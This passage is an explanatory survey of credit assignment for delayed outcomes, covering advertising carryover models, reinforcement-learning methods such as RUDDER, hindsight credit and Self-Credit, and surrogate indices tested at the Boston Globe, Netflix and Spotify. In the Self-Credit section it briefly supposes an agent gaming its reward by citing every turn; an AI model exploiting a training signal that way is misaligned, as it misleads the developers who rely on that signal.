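The agent first explores by showing some customers an advertisement in the first round and another after a set gap, while showing others none. It estimates the immediate effects from rounds with an advertisement, and then the delay factors from rounds without one. If the immediate effects predict 200 conversions at full strength and the agent records 90, the delay factor is 0.45. Because the two steps use separate data, errors in the delay factors don't distort the estimates of the immediate effects. After exploring, the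 agent bids using the most favorable estimates consistent with its data, so it tends to keep testing promising options.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total regret over *T* customers grows no faster than roughly

$$p\,H^2\sqrt{T}$$

where *p* is the number of characteristics recorded for each customer. Cheng and colleagues tested the agent in simulations with three rounds per customer, against a simple policy of always winning the auction:

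| Customers so far | Regret of the learning agent | Regret of always bidding |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,770 | 228 |
| 5,000 | 8,465 | 2,373 |
| 15,000 | 8,505 | 7,142 |
| 20,000 | 8,525 | 9,568 |

The learning agent makes almost all of its mistakes early and takes more than 15,000 customers to overtake the simple policy. That policy was hard to beat because each advertisement was worth about five times its cost and the effects faded quickly. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about slow effects, and Cheng and colleagues haven't tested the agent on real auctions.

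Unlike Badanidiyuru and colleagues' agent, this one gets no credit for conversions after the last round. A developer could extend the newer model to cover months, but going from 3 rounds to 30 would multiply the regret bound by a hundred. The model also considers only the last two advertisements. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding the total number seen to the state, which would bring the model closer to adstock.

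### When the assumed decay is wrong

An error in δ matters most when δ is high, because the total effect is proportional to 1/(1 − δ). Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the total by 14%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. Suppose the agent in the earlier example assumes δ is 0.9 when it is actually 0.8. It expects each dollar of advertising to earn $1.50, but each dollar earns only 75 cents, so the agent loses money. If the assumed δ is too low, the agent undervalues slow effects, as it would with a short attribution window.

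The best budget also depends on δ. In Nerlove and Arrow's model, as Grabowski sets it out, the best ratio of advertising to sales is proportional to the immediate effect of advertising divided by the sum of the company's discount rate and the rate at which goodwill wears out. Heusch's mix model estimated that the stock loses 50% of its value each week, when it actually loses 80%. If the immediate effect were estimated correctly and the discount rate were negligible, that error would make the recommended ratio 1.6 times the best one.

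A wrong estimate of carryover can also lead a company to time its advertising badly. Fry and colleagues explain that long-lasting effects may favor bursts of advertising with rests between them, while short ones may favor continuous advertising. If a company estimated a six-week half-life from two-monthly data when the true half-life was under one week, it might pause its advertising for weeks even though the effect had almost disappeared.

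Even a careful estimate of δ gives wrong predictions if the effect doesn't fade geometrically. The mattress company's introduction campaign drops from 20 sales in the first week to about 7 in the second, but then holds steady for months. Fitting adstock to the first two weeks would give a δ of 0.35 and predict about 31 sales in total, but the campaign sells 200. An experiment that follows sales for months can reveal the error, but an agent that uses the 31 as its reward will stop buying the campaign and never observe the other 169 sales.

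## Passing credit back to early actions in reinforcement learning

Adstock credits an early advertisement by assuming a curve for how its effect fades, and it fails when the effect follows a different curve. Many researchers in reinforcement learning prefer to keep the episode open until the outcome arrives and let the learning algorithm find the early actions that led to it. Over many attempts, episodes that include a helpful action should end better than similar episodes without it, however long the delay. It is hard to detect this difference without an enormous number of episodes.

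### Temporal-difference learning

A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each situation. The agent could estimate it by waiting for episodes to finish and averaging their returns, which is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. After each step, it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

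The agent then adjusts the old estimate by a fraction of δ, say 10%. Suppose it expects $10 from a typical new customer and $30 from one who has visited the company's website. When a new customer visits the site, δ is $20 (ignoring discounting), and the estimate for new customers rises to $12 before that customer has bought anything.

This works well over a few steps but is slow over many, because each estimate is updated only from the next one. Take a task with ten steps and a single reward at the end. The first episode changes only the estimate for the last step, so at first the method resembles last-click attribution. The second episode changes the last two estimates. If each update moves an estimate 10% of the way to its target, then after 50 episodes the estimate for the last step has reached 99% of its correct value and the estimate for the first step only 2%. The first step's estimate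 takes nearly 100 episodes to get halfway.

In this example, the wait grows roughly in proportion to the delay. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo methods avoid this problem because they use the final return to update the estimated value of every action immediately. But that return also depends on everything else that happened in the episode, so the estimates are noisy.

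### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. The agent keeps a trace for each recent action, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step. Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another number between 0 and 1. When a surprise δ arrives *k* steps later, the action gets (γλ)^*k* of it. The total credit for the action at step *t* is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

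Setting λ to 0 gives one-step temporal-difference learning, and setting it to 1 gives the full discounted return. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, an action gets 54% of a temporal-difference error that occurs ten steps later, 5% of one after 50 steps and 0.2% of one after 100.

A trace is mathematically the same as adstock, but adstock's decay rate is an estimate of how long advertising works, while a developer chooses λ to reduce noise. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that such methods have to rely mainly on time to assign credit. If a customer sees the mattress introduction in January and buys in June, a trace gives most of the credit to whatever the agent did in June.

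Removing the decay brings the noise back. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, consider an early action whose reward comes only after a long interval full of unrelated rewards. Without discounting, the ratio of signal to noise in what the agent learns about that action is approximately

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}\big[\sum_{\text{interval}} r_t\big] \times C + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no interval}]}$$

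where Δθ is the update to the policy and *C* doesn't depend on the rewards. Once the unrelated rewards account for most of the noise, doubling their variance halves the ratio, and the agent needs twice as many episodes. Lewis and Rao found the same difficulty in advertising experiments, where ordinary purchases hide the few that an advertisement caused.

### Return redistribution

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the reward to the point in the episode where the outcome became more likely. It first collects completed episodes and their returns. It then trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence while keeping a memory of it, to predict the final return at every step. The new reward for each step is the change in that prediction:

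$$c_t = \hat{R}_t - \hat{R}_{t-1}$$

Suppose an agent deals with one customer for six months. The network initially predicts a 3% chance of a purchase. The prediction rises to 8% when the agent shows the introduction, stays there for four months, rises to 30% when the customer visits the website, and reaches 100% when the customer buys. Each event gets credit equal to the rise in the prediction, so the introduction gets 5 percentage points, the visit gets 22 and the purchase gets 70. Together with the initial 3 points, these add up to 100, or one sale.

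If the customer never buys, the introduction still gets its 5 points, and the network subtracts them at a later step. The agent can therefore learn the introduction's value without noise from whether each customer bought. In the ideal case, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero at every step, so the agent only has to average the immediate rewards.

Predictions are never perfect, so RUDDER adds any remaining error as a final reward. The new rewards then always add up to the original return, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same, although poor predictions still slow learning.

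One of the tasks used to test RUDDER closely resembles the choice between a quick sale and a slow one. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but gains 150 at the end, while any other start gains 50 immediately. Across three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than the alternatives, and its lead over a method with eligibility traces grew roughly exponentially with the delay.

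The gains were smaller on 52 Atari video games. RUDDER's final average score was higher than a standard method's in 29 games and lower in 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as *Bowling*, where the score depends on how the player steers the ball long before it hits the pins. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution can create spurious rewards. In the Atari tests, they had to cut the games into pieces of 500 frames.

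Later methods simplify the redistribution. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that spreads the return evenly over all steps, and another that fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return. A third fits the rewards using random samples of steps, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

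### Transporting value through memory

Hung and colleagues use the agent's memory to connect a late reward with an early action. In one of their tasks, the agent starts in a room with a key, which earns no reward when picked up. The agent then spends 30 seconds collecting apples for points, and finally reaches a door that opens only if it has the key.

The agent stores a memory at every step and looks up old memories when they help it predict its return. At first it picks up the key only occasionally, by chance. But once it has seen the door open a few times, it learns to check its memory for the key whenever it stands in front of the door, because having the key predicts a reward. The method, Temporal Value Transport, treats a strong lookup of this kind as a sign that the remembered moment mattered. It adds part of the value predicted at the door to the reward for that earlier moment:

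$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat{V}_{t'+1}$$

Here *t*′ is the time of the lookup, *w* is how strongly the agent attended to the memory from time *t*, and α is a discount that applies once per transport, however many steps it spans. The agent then learns to pick up the key as if doing so had earned points immediately. The method skips recent memories, which ordinary temporal-difference learning can handle.

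The agents without value transport failed to pick up the key reliably. In another task, the agent had to look for a colored square before the apple phase and choose the matching color afterwards. The points from apples typically varied by about 25 per episode, and only the agent with value transport learned to look for the square. A simpler agent without discounting also learned the key task, but only when the points from apples hardly varied. Noise in the interval was therefore a large part of the problem, as the formula predicts.

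A lookup shows that a memory helps prediction, but the remembered action may not have caused the reward. Hung and colleagues call their method heuristic and warn that spurious lookups can bias the agent. On ordinary tasks that didn't need long-term credit, the method did slightly worse on one and about as well on many others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that, unlike RUDDER, the method doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

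### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and ask how much more common an action is among episodes that ended that way. Let π be the probability that the policy picks an action in a given situation, and let *h* be the share of episodes with return *Z* in which it picked that action there. The action's credit is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, Z)}\right) Z$$

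Suppose the policy picks an action 20% of the time, and that action appears in 50% of the episodes that end with the same return. The action receives credit for 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 of the return. If it appeared in only 20% of those episodes, it would receive no credit, because it would be no more common there than usual. If it appeared in 10%, its credit would be −1 times the return.

Averaging over 1,000 episodes shows why this amount is right. The agent takes the action in 200 episodes, and 100 of those succeed. Another 100 successes come from the other 800 episodes. Each success earns $100 and each failure earns nothing, so the average is $20 across all episodes and $50 across those with the action. The action's advantage is the difference, $30. The hindsight credit for the action is $60 in each of its 100 successes and zero in its 100 failures, which also averages $30.

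Time doesn't appear in the formula, so an action can get full credit for an outcome that comes a thousand steps later. Irrelevant actions get none on average, even if they come immediately before the reward. In a second version of the method, the agent multiplies later rewards by *h*/π, which is 2.5 in this example, so the average return of $20 becomes the same $50.

The agent has to estimate *h*. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as an ordinary prediction task in which a model learns to predict which action the agent took from the situation and what happened later. The paper also raises the question of how to learn these probabilities efficiently from limited data. Small errors in the estimate can badly distort the credit. If the true *h* is 0.05 and the model estimates 0.01, the credit changes from −3 to −19 times the return. *Hindsight-DICE*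 (2023) also treats estimating the ratio as a practical obstacle to using the method.

### Why GRPO gives every step the same credit

GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, uses only one number per attempt as its learning signal. It doesn't estimate how well an attempt is going partway through, so it can't distinguish steps that improved the agent's chances from steps that worsened them. A value function could provide that estimate, but for language models this usually means training a second network about as large as the first. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) describes such training as memory-intensive and unstable.

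Giving every action equal credit does less harm in short tasks, where a few decisions determine the result. Zhang cites one setup in which software-engineering agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and reports that episodes can exceed 500,000 tokens. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task. Agents trained with equal credit can fall into repetitive behavior because the signal is too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, also finds that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating feedback for individual steps.

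### HCAPO and GraphHCA

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, applies hindsight to language-model agents without training a separate model for *h*. After a successful attempt, it adds the outcome to the agent's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each of the agent's actions. Actions more probable than the attempt's average get more credit. HCAPO adds this to the usual GRPO credit, so the overall result still affects the credit each action gets. The extra pass takes only about 8% of training time because the model only scores existing text.

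The calculation departs from the theory by dividing each action's hindsight probability by the average for the attempt instead of by the action's original probability π, which is hard to work out for actions made of free text. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, and a decisive one rises from 0.2 to 0.5 once the outcome is known. The true ratios are 1 and 2.5. If the attempt's average is 0.6, HCAPO calculates 1.5 and 0.83 (before it caps extreme values), so the routine action gets more credit than the decisive one.

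Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid estimating *h* altogether. If an action always has the same result in a given situation, the hindsight ratio simplifies to

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

where Φ is the probability of eventual success and *s*′ is the situation the action leads to. An action that takes the agent from a 20% chance of success to a 50% chance has a ratio of 2.5, as in the earlier example.

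To estimate Φ, GraphHCA combines eight attempts at the same task into one map, where attempts that reach an identical situation share a point. It then works backwards from the successes and failures, averaging over the actions the agent took at each point and discounting by 5% per step so that detours lower the estimate. The credit for each action is the logarithm of the ratio, which the method compares with the credit of other actions taken from the same point. A good step in a failed attempt can therefore earn positive step-level credit if other attempts succeeded from there.

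Both methods were tested on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a suitable product. The success rates below are all for the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares steps taken from the same situation in different attempts.

| Method | Reported by | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tan and colleagues | 77.6% | 66.1% |
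| GiGPO | Tan and colleagues | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GRPO | Zhu and colleagues | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO | Zhu and colleagues | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| GraphHCA | Zhu and colleagues | 96.9% | 82.4% |

Step-level credit clearly helps on ALFWorld, where it beats GRPO by 13 to 24 points. The WebShop results are much less certain, because GRPO's score differs by more than nine points between the two papers and the higher score is above HCAPO's. HCAPO beats GiGPO by only about a point on each benchmark, which is within the variation between training runs.

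GraphHCA's advantage depends on the environment responding the same way every time and on exactly the same situations recurring across attempts. A simulated kitchen meets both conditions, but advertising to customers doesn't, since two people can respond differently to the same advertisement and hardly any two have the same history.

### Self-Credit

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta and two universities, describes a method for training agents to answer difficult questions by searching through documents. When the record of an attempt gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the earlier turns that contained critical evidence. The method uses these citations as a first guess at which turns deserve credit.

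An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the method checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It matches similar turns across attempts, such as searches that found many of the same documents. If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed attempt does, the turn gets extra credit. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets only the ordinary GRPO credit in the successful attempts. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful attempt does, it can get a larger penalty.

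On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require several searches, the results were:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| SUPO (summaries without step-level credit) | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| ECHO (credits selected turns in successes) | 32.1% | 41.4% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| Self-Credit without comparing attempts | 28.9% | 41.0% |

The last row suggests that the agent's own judgement isn't enough, since with the smaller model, citations alone did worse than summaries without any step-level credit. The comparison with other attempts accounts for most of the gain. The penalty for repeated failures is especially important, because without it the smaller model learned to keep searching and never commit to an answer. The test has only 83 questions, so the larger model's 5.6-point lead over ECHO is fewer than five questions, although Yin and colleagues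 averaged the main results over three runs. Self-Credit also beat GRPO by about five points on two other research benchmarks, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the placement of credit matters. Its method mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and gives step-level credit more weight where the agent's response was more surprising. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks. When the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt, so that the same weights fell on the wrong steps, success dropped to 88.5%, below the 93.1% achieved with a fixed mixture.

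### When the log can't settle the question

A method that improves success rates helps training, but it may still give individual steps the wrong credit. Zhang's proof that two opposite causes can produce the same log also applies to hindsight. In the advertising version, half of all shoppers saw the advertisement and everybody bought, so half of the buyers had seen it. The hindsight formula therefore gives the advertisement a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0, whether it raised sales or lowered them.

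Zhang also proves that a step's effect can be measured if a developer can restore the exact situation before the step, try two different actions from there, and continue both attempts under the same rules. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased measure of the effect. This is practical for a coding agent in a sandbox, where the developer can save the files and running programs. Feeding the old text back to the model isn't the same, because it restores neither the outside environment nor the model's exact internal state.

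An advertising agent can't restore a customer to the state they were in last January, but it can choose actions at random among customers who look the same to it, as a holdout does. The hindsight method then measures the same effect as a holdout by comparing how often buyers saw the advertisement with how often people in general did. When actions aren't randomized and earlier states can't be restored, Zhang classes a model's judgement or a ratio of policy probabilities as a proxy for causal credit, though it may still be useful in training.

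### Outcomes that arrive after the score

All these methods divide an outcome that training has observed. They supply no information about one that arrives after the episode has received its score. Suppose the mattress company's agent shows the reminder to a random half of its audience and the introduction to the other half, and treats each person as one episode. With the purchase rates from the earlier example, the hindsight formula gives:

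| | Scored on day seven | Scored after all purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder: people who buy | 4.5% | 5% |
| Introduction: people who buy | 3.2% | 8% |
| Share of buyers who saw the introduction | 42% | 62% |
| Introduction's credit per sale | −0.20 | +0.19 |

The formula is correct in both columns. By day seven, the introduction has led to fewer recorded sales than the reminder, so the agent learns to avoid the introduction, even though it is the better advertisement. More episodes or a better estimate of *h* would only make the −0.20 more precise.

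The other methods also can't learn from purchases made after the recorded episode ends. RUDDER learns from completed episodes, and the rewards it assigns add up to the return the company recorded. Value transport can't start from a purchase in June if the episode ended in January. With seven-day episodes, HCAPO would count a customer who buys on day eight as a failure, so there would be no success to credit to earlier actions. Temporal-difference learning can include value from beyond the end of an episode, as it did for the hopping robot, but it can't learn the value of late purchases from seven-day episodes.

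This problem doesn't arise in the benchmarks because their outcomes are available as soon as the agent finishes. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps, and WebShop usually allows at most 15. High scores on these benchmarks are evidence that an algorithm can find the important steps in a completed task. That ability is still useful for a long advertising campaign once the sales have been recorded.

A company could store its episodes and assign credit six months later. With hindsight, it might correctly identify the introductions that led to sales. But the agent would have kept buying advertisements in the meantime, and the late results would come from choices made by an older policy. The company would have to correct for the difference between the two policies before using those results to train the current one.

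## Predicting late outcomes from early signs

A company that waits six months to assign credit learns the results too late to improve that campaign, but its records show which early signs tended to come before a late sale. If the company looks for the same signs in people who saw a new advertisement last week, it can predict their later purchases and credit the advertisement now.

### The surrogate index

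Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turn this idea into a method for combining several early measures, which they call surrogates. The method needs two sets of data. The past data contain people's early measures and late outcomes, but needn't show who received which treatment. The new experiment shows who received the treatment and what their early measures were, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. The surrogate index is the average late outcome among past people with the same early measures:

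$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}\left[\,Y \mid S=s,\; X=x\,\right]$$

Here *Y* is the late outcome, *S* is the set of early measures, and *X* is whatever the company knew about the person beforehand. The estimated long-run effect in a randomized experiment is the average index in the test group minus the average in the holdout.

Suppose the mattress company shows the introduction to a test group and sorts everybody by what they did in the first seven days. It already knows how often people in each category bought within six months in the past:

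| First seven days | Bought within six months in the past | Test group | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 100% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Compared models on the website | 21% | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Neither | 1% | 77.8% | 94.0% |
| **Predicted buyers** | | **8.0%** | **3.0%** |

The index predicts that the introduction causes 5.0 purchases per hundred people, while a seven-day holdout would count only 2.2. The company can estimate the larger figure after a week because past records supply the information missing from the seven-day log. If the method's assumptions hold, the estimate can also be more precise than one based on actual late sales, because it leaves out chance variation in later purchases.

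### Three assumptions

The treatment must be unconfounded, meaning that once the company has adjusted for what it knew beforehand, nothing else that affects the outcome also determines who gets the treatment. Randomization ensures this. If the company instead showed the introduction to people who had been reading mattress reviews, more of them would compare models even without seeing it, and the index would overstate the advertisement's effect.

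The early measures must also capture the action's whole effect on the late outcome, an assumption known as surrogacy. Some people may remember the advertisement, do nothing for five months and then buy in a shop. The index puts them in the "neither" category and gives each a 1% chance of buying, whether or not they saw the advertisement. If seeing it raised that chance to 3%, the index would miss about 1.6 purchases per hundred people. Athey and colleagues give an example from education, where smaller classes may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't fully measure.

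The last assumption, comparability, is that early measures relate to late outcomes in the same way in the new experiment as in the past data. If a cheaper rival has since opened and only 10% of people who compare models now go on to buy, the introduction's true effect is 3.4 points, but the index still predicts 5.0. The past data must also include people with early measures like those in the new experiment, or the company has no basis for its prediction.

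These assumptions can't be checked with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy or comparability fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. The index still measures the treatment's effect on a weighted set of early measures, but that effect may differ from the effect on late sales.

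### The surrogate paradox

An action can improve an early measure but worsen the late outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. This can happen even in a randomized experiment where the action affects the late outcome only through the early measure. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. Past data therefore show a strong link between viewing and staying subscribed, but part of it comes from free time, and persuading a busy person to watch another hour won't give them more free time. An index built on this link will exaggerate the benefit of extra viewing.

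In a more extreme case, the index predicts an improvement when the actual effect is harmful. Suppose a change to the service leads 500 loyal subscribers to watch two more hours a week and 500 wavering ones to watch half an hour less. The loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, but 25 of the wavering ones cancel because of the change. Average viewing rises by 45 minutes a week, so an index based on it predicts better retention, even though retention falls.

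Using several early measures makes this less likely. If the service also tracked whether each person's viewing was falling, it might notice the 500 people who were losing interest.

### Tests against known outcomes

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training program in California whose participants researchers had followed for nine years. In Riverside, where 4,405 people were assigned to the program and 1,040 to a control group, it raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set Riverside's late results aside and tried to predict them from its early results, using the experience of 13,725 people in three other places to build the index. They compared this with simply assuming that the average effect so far would continue:

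| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so after six quarters the early average was nearly twice the true figure. The index was close by then, but far too low with only one or two quarters of data. A developer choosing the number of quarters in advance wouldn't have known that six was enough. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that matched long-run results in earlier studies, so that later studies of similar programs can reuse them.

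*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used the index to choose actions, which is closer to what an agent does. *The Boston Globe* wanted to maximize its revenue over three years by choosing which digital subscribers to offer a discount. In an August 2018 experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, it lowered the price for 806 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Subscribers with a higher predicted risk of cancelling were more likely to get the discount, but everyone had some chance of getting it.

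As early measures, Yang and colleagues took six months of revenue and the number of articles each subscriber read in the 20 most visited sections of the website. They used older subscribers' records to predict long-run revenue from these measures, and then trained a policy to decide who should get a discount. After 18 months, they could check such policies against actual revenue:

| What the policy learned from | Result, measured by 18-month revenue |
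|---|---|
| Revenue in the first 1 to 6 months | Not detectably better than giving no discounts |
| Surrogate index, 1 month of data | Not detectably better than giving no discounts |
| Surrogate index, 2 to 6 months of data | Better than giving no discounts |

A short-term objective undervalues the discount. Giving it to a subscriber who would have stayed anyway costs about $15.50. If it saves a subscriber who was about to cancel, and who then stays, it brings in about $165 over six months and $525 over 18. To break even, the discount has to save nearly 9% of the people who get it when judged on six-month revenue, but only 3% when judged on 18-month revenue. One month of data may be too little even for the index, because the discount lasts eight weeks and the data can't show how subscribers react when the full price returns.

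Yang and colleagues also trained a policy on the actual 18-month revenue. The policy based on six months of early measures earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. This is good evidence that using the index instead of waiting for the 18-month results sacrificed little revenue. The comparison with policies based on short-term revenue is weaker evidence, because Yang and colleagues compared each kind of policy with giving no discounts. Two policies can get different results on that test even if the difference between them is small. The estimate that the method would earn the newspaper $4–5 million over three years also relies partly on revenue that the index predicted.

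Choosing an action requires less accuracy than measuring its effect. If a discount would add $40 but the index predicts $10, the policy still makes the right choice. Yang and colleagues prove that the index leads to the best policy as long as it correctly predicts the sign of every difference between actions for every type of customer. This is most likely when an action clearly works for some people and clearly fails for others, and less likely when many effects are close to zero.

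The largest test comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 experiments on its recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 variants in total. For each variant, they used the first 14 days to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the resulting conclusion with the one from the full 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time. This is less impressive given that about 79% of variants had no significant effect after 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have matched about 79% of the conclusions.

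Precision and recall are more informative. Suppose Netflix launches every variant with a significant positive effect. Of the variants it would have launched based on the index after 14 days, 79% also had a significant positive effect after 63 days (the precision). Of all the variants with a significant positive effect after 63 days, it would have launched 65% (the recall). None of the variants it would have launched had a significant negative effect, so its mistakes were mostly missed opportunities.

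A company that finds only 65% of its good ideas needs about 53% more experiments to find the same number, but shorter tests could let it run up to four times as many experiments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the faster cycle is probably worth it. However, the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the two are bound to agree somewhat, and 63 days is still a short time for a mattress. All the variants also changed the same kind of algorithm.

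### Hidden causes and noisy measures

Companies that run many experiments can use the old ones to separate the effect of an early measure from the effect of hidden causes such as free time. Random assignment makes free time about equally common in every group. If the groups that a treatment led to watch more also stayed longer, the extra viewing probably helped. To keep chance differences between groups from creating a false link, Bibaut and colleagues split each group in two, as Chou did with the Netflix experiments on clicks and plays. With one early measure, their estimate of its effect is

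$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sum_a \bar{S}_{a,0}\,\bar{Y}_{a,1}}{\sum_a \bar{S}_{a,0}\,\bar{S}_{a,1}}$$

where *a* runs over the groups in all past experiments, the bars are averages for each half of a group, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the two halves. Luck in one half has no connection with luck in the other, so it cancels out over many experiments.

A single number β would still be wrong for both loyal and wavering subscribers, because an extra hour matters only for the wavering ones. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) replaces β with a curve. This would help if the wavering subscribers also watched the least, since the curve could be steep for light viewers and flat for heavy ones.

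A company without a stock of old experiments might use other measurements that reflect the hidden cause. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, show that two kinds are enough under certain conditions. In job training, the hidden cause might be ability or motivation. A test score from before the training reflects it without affecting later employment, and a survey of confidence after the training reflects it without directly affecting later earnings. Neither measures motivation accurately, but the method uses the relation between them to correct for what both miss. In a test on Job Corps, an American training program, the method's estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased.

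Hung and Chen still have to assume that the treatment works only through the early measures. If the introduction leads people to buy in a shop months later without any early sign, this method will miss those sales too.

Early measures can also be noisy signs of something the company can't observe, such as how much a customer likes the brand. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that the noise shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. With *k* equally good measures of one hidden state, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

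$$\frac{k\sigma_S^2}{k\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Here σ_S² is the variance of the hidden state and σ_E² is the variance of the noise in each measure. If the noise variance is four times the state's, one measure recovers 20% of the effect, four recover 50% and 36 recover 90%. In the paper's simulations with several hidden states, ridge regression, which keeps every measure and shrinks all the weights, did better than picking the ten measures that seemed most predictive. The top ten often included some that had looked good by luck.

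Lal and colleagues find that when there are several hidden states, the noise shrinks effects on the poorly measured ones more. This can change the ranking of actions, which would stay the same if every effect shrank by the same share, as it does when all advertisements have the same delays. Suppose a discount works by making the mattress seem cheap, which clicks on coupons reveal well, and the introduction works by making the brand familiar, which clicks hardly reveal. If the index recovers 90% of the discount's three-point effect and 30% of the introduction's five-point effect, it estimates them at 2.7 and 1.5 points. The order is wrong again, and adding more measures of interest in coupons wouldn't correct it.

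### Bandits that learn from partial outcomes

The surrogate index makes one prediction from one set of early measures, but a bandit algorithm can revise its prediction every day as more outcome data arrives. *Impatient Bandits* describes how Spotify does this for podcasts, where the reward is a listener's engagement over the 60 days after discovering a show.

The algorithm starts with a prior learned from older shows, which includes how much engagement varies between shows and how closely engagement on one day predicts engagement on another. Suppose 20% of listeners return to a typical show the next day, and each extra percentage point goes with 0.3 more days of listening over the two months. A new show has a 30% return rate, but among only a few listeners, so the algorithm might count half of the 10-point difference and predict 1.5 more days of listening than for a typical show. As more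 listeners try the show and the first ones reach day 10 or day 40, the prediction depends less on the prior and more on what they did.

The algorithm chooses what to recommend by Thompson sampling, which means it draws a random value for each show from its range of plausible values and picks the show with the highest draw. It therefore keeps trying shows whose value is uncertain and seldom picks ones that will probably do badly.

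The researchers used real listening records to simulate choosing among 200 shows. An algorithm that learned only from whether people came back on the second day never stopped making serious mistakes. One that waited for complete 60-day outcomes did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The algorithm that used partial outcomes did only slightly worse than an imaginary one that saw all 60 days of outcomes immediately. Its advantage came mainly from its prior, which was learned from how past listeners had behaved. With an uninformative prior, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited.

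Spotify then tested the predictions on hundreds of millions of users over two months. The control group got recommendations from a model that learned only from complete 60-day outcomes, so it treated all new shows as equally likely to keep listeners. Using partial outcomes led to over 50% more days of listening per recommendation shown for recently released shows, and 7% more across all shows. Slightly fewer recommendations led people to try a show, so the change would have looked like a loss if judged by immediate success. The live system ranked shows by predicted value and did not explore on purpose, so the test is stronger evidence for the predictions than for the complete bandit algorithm.

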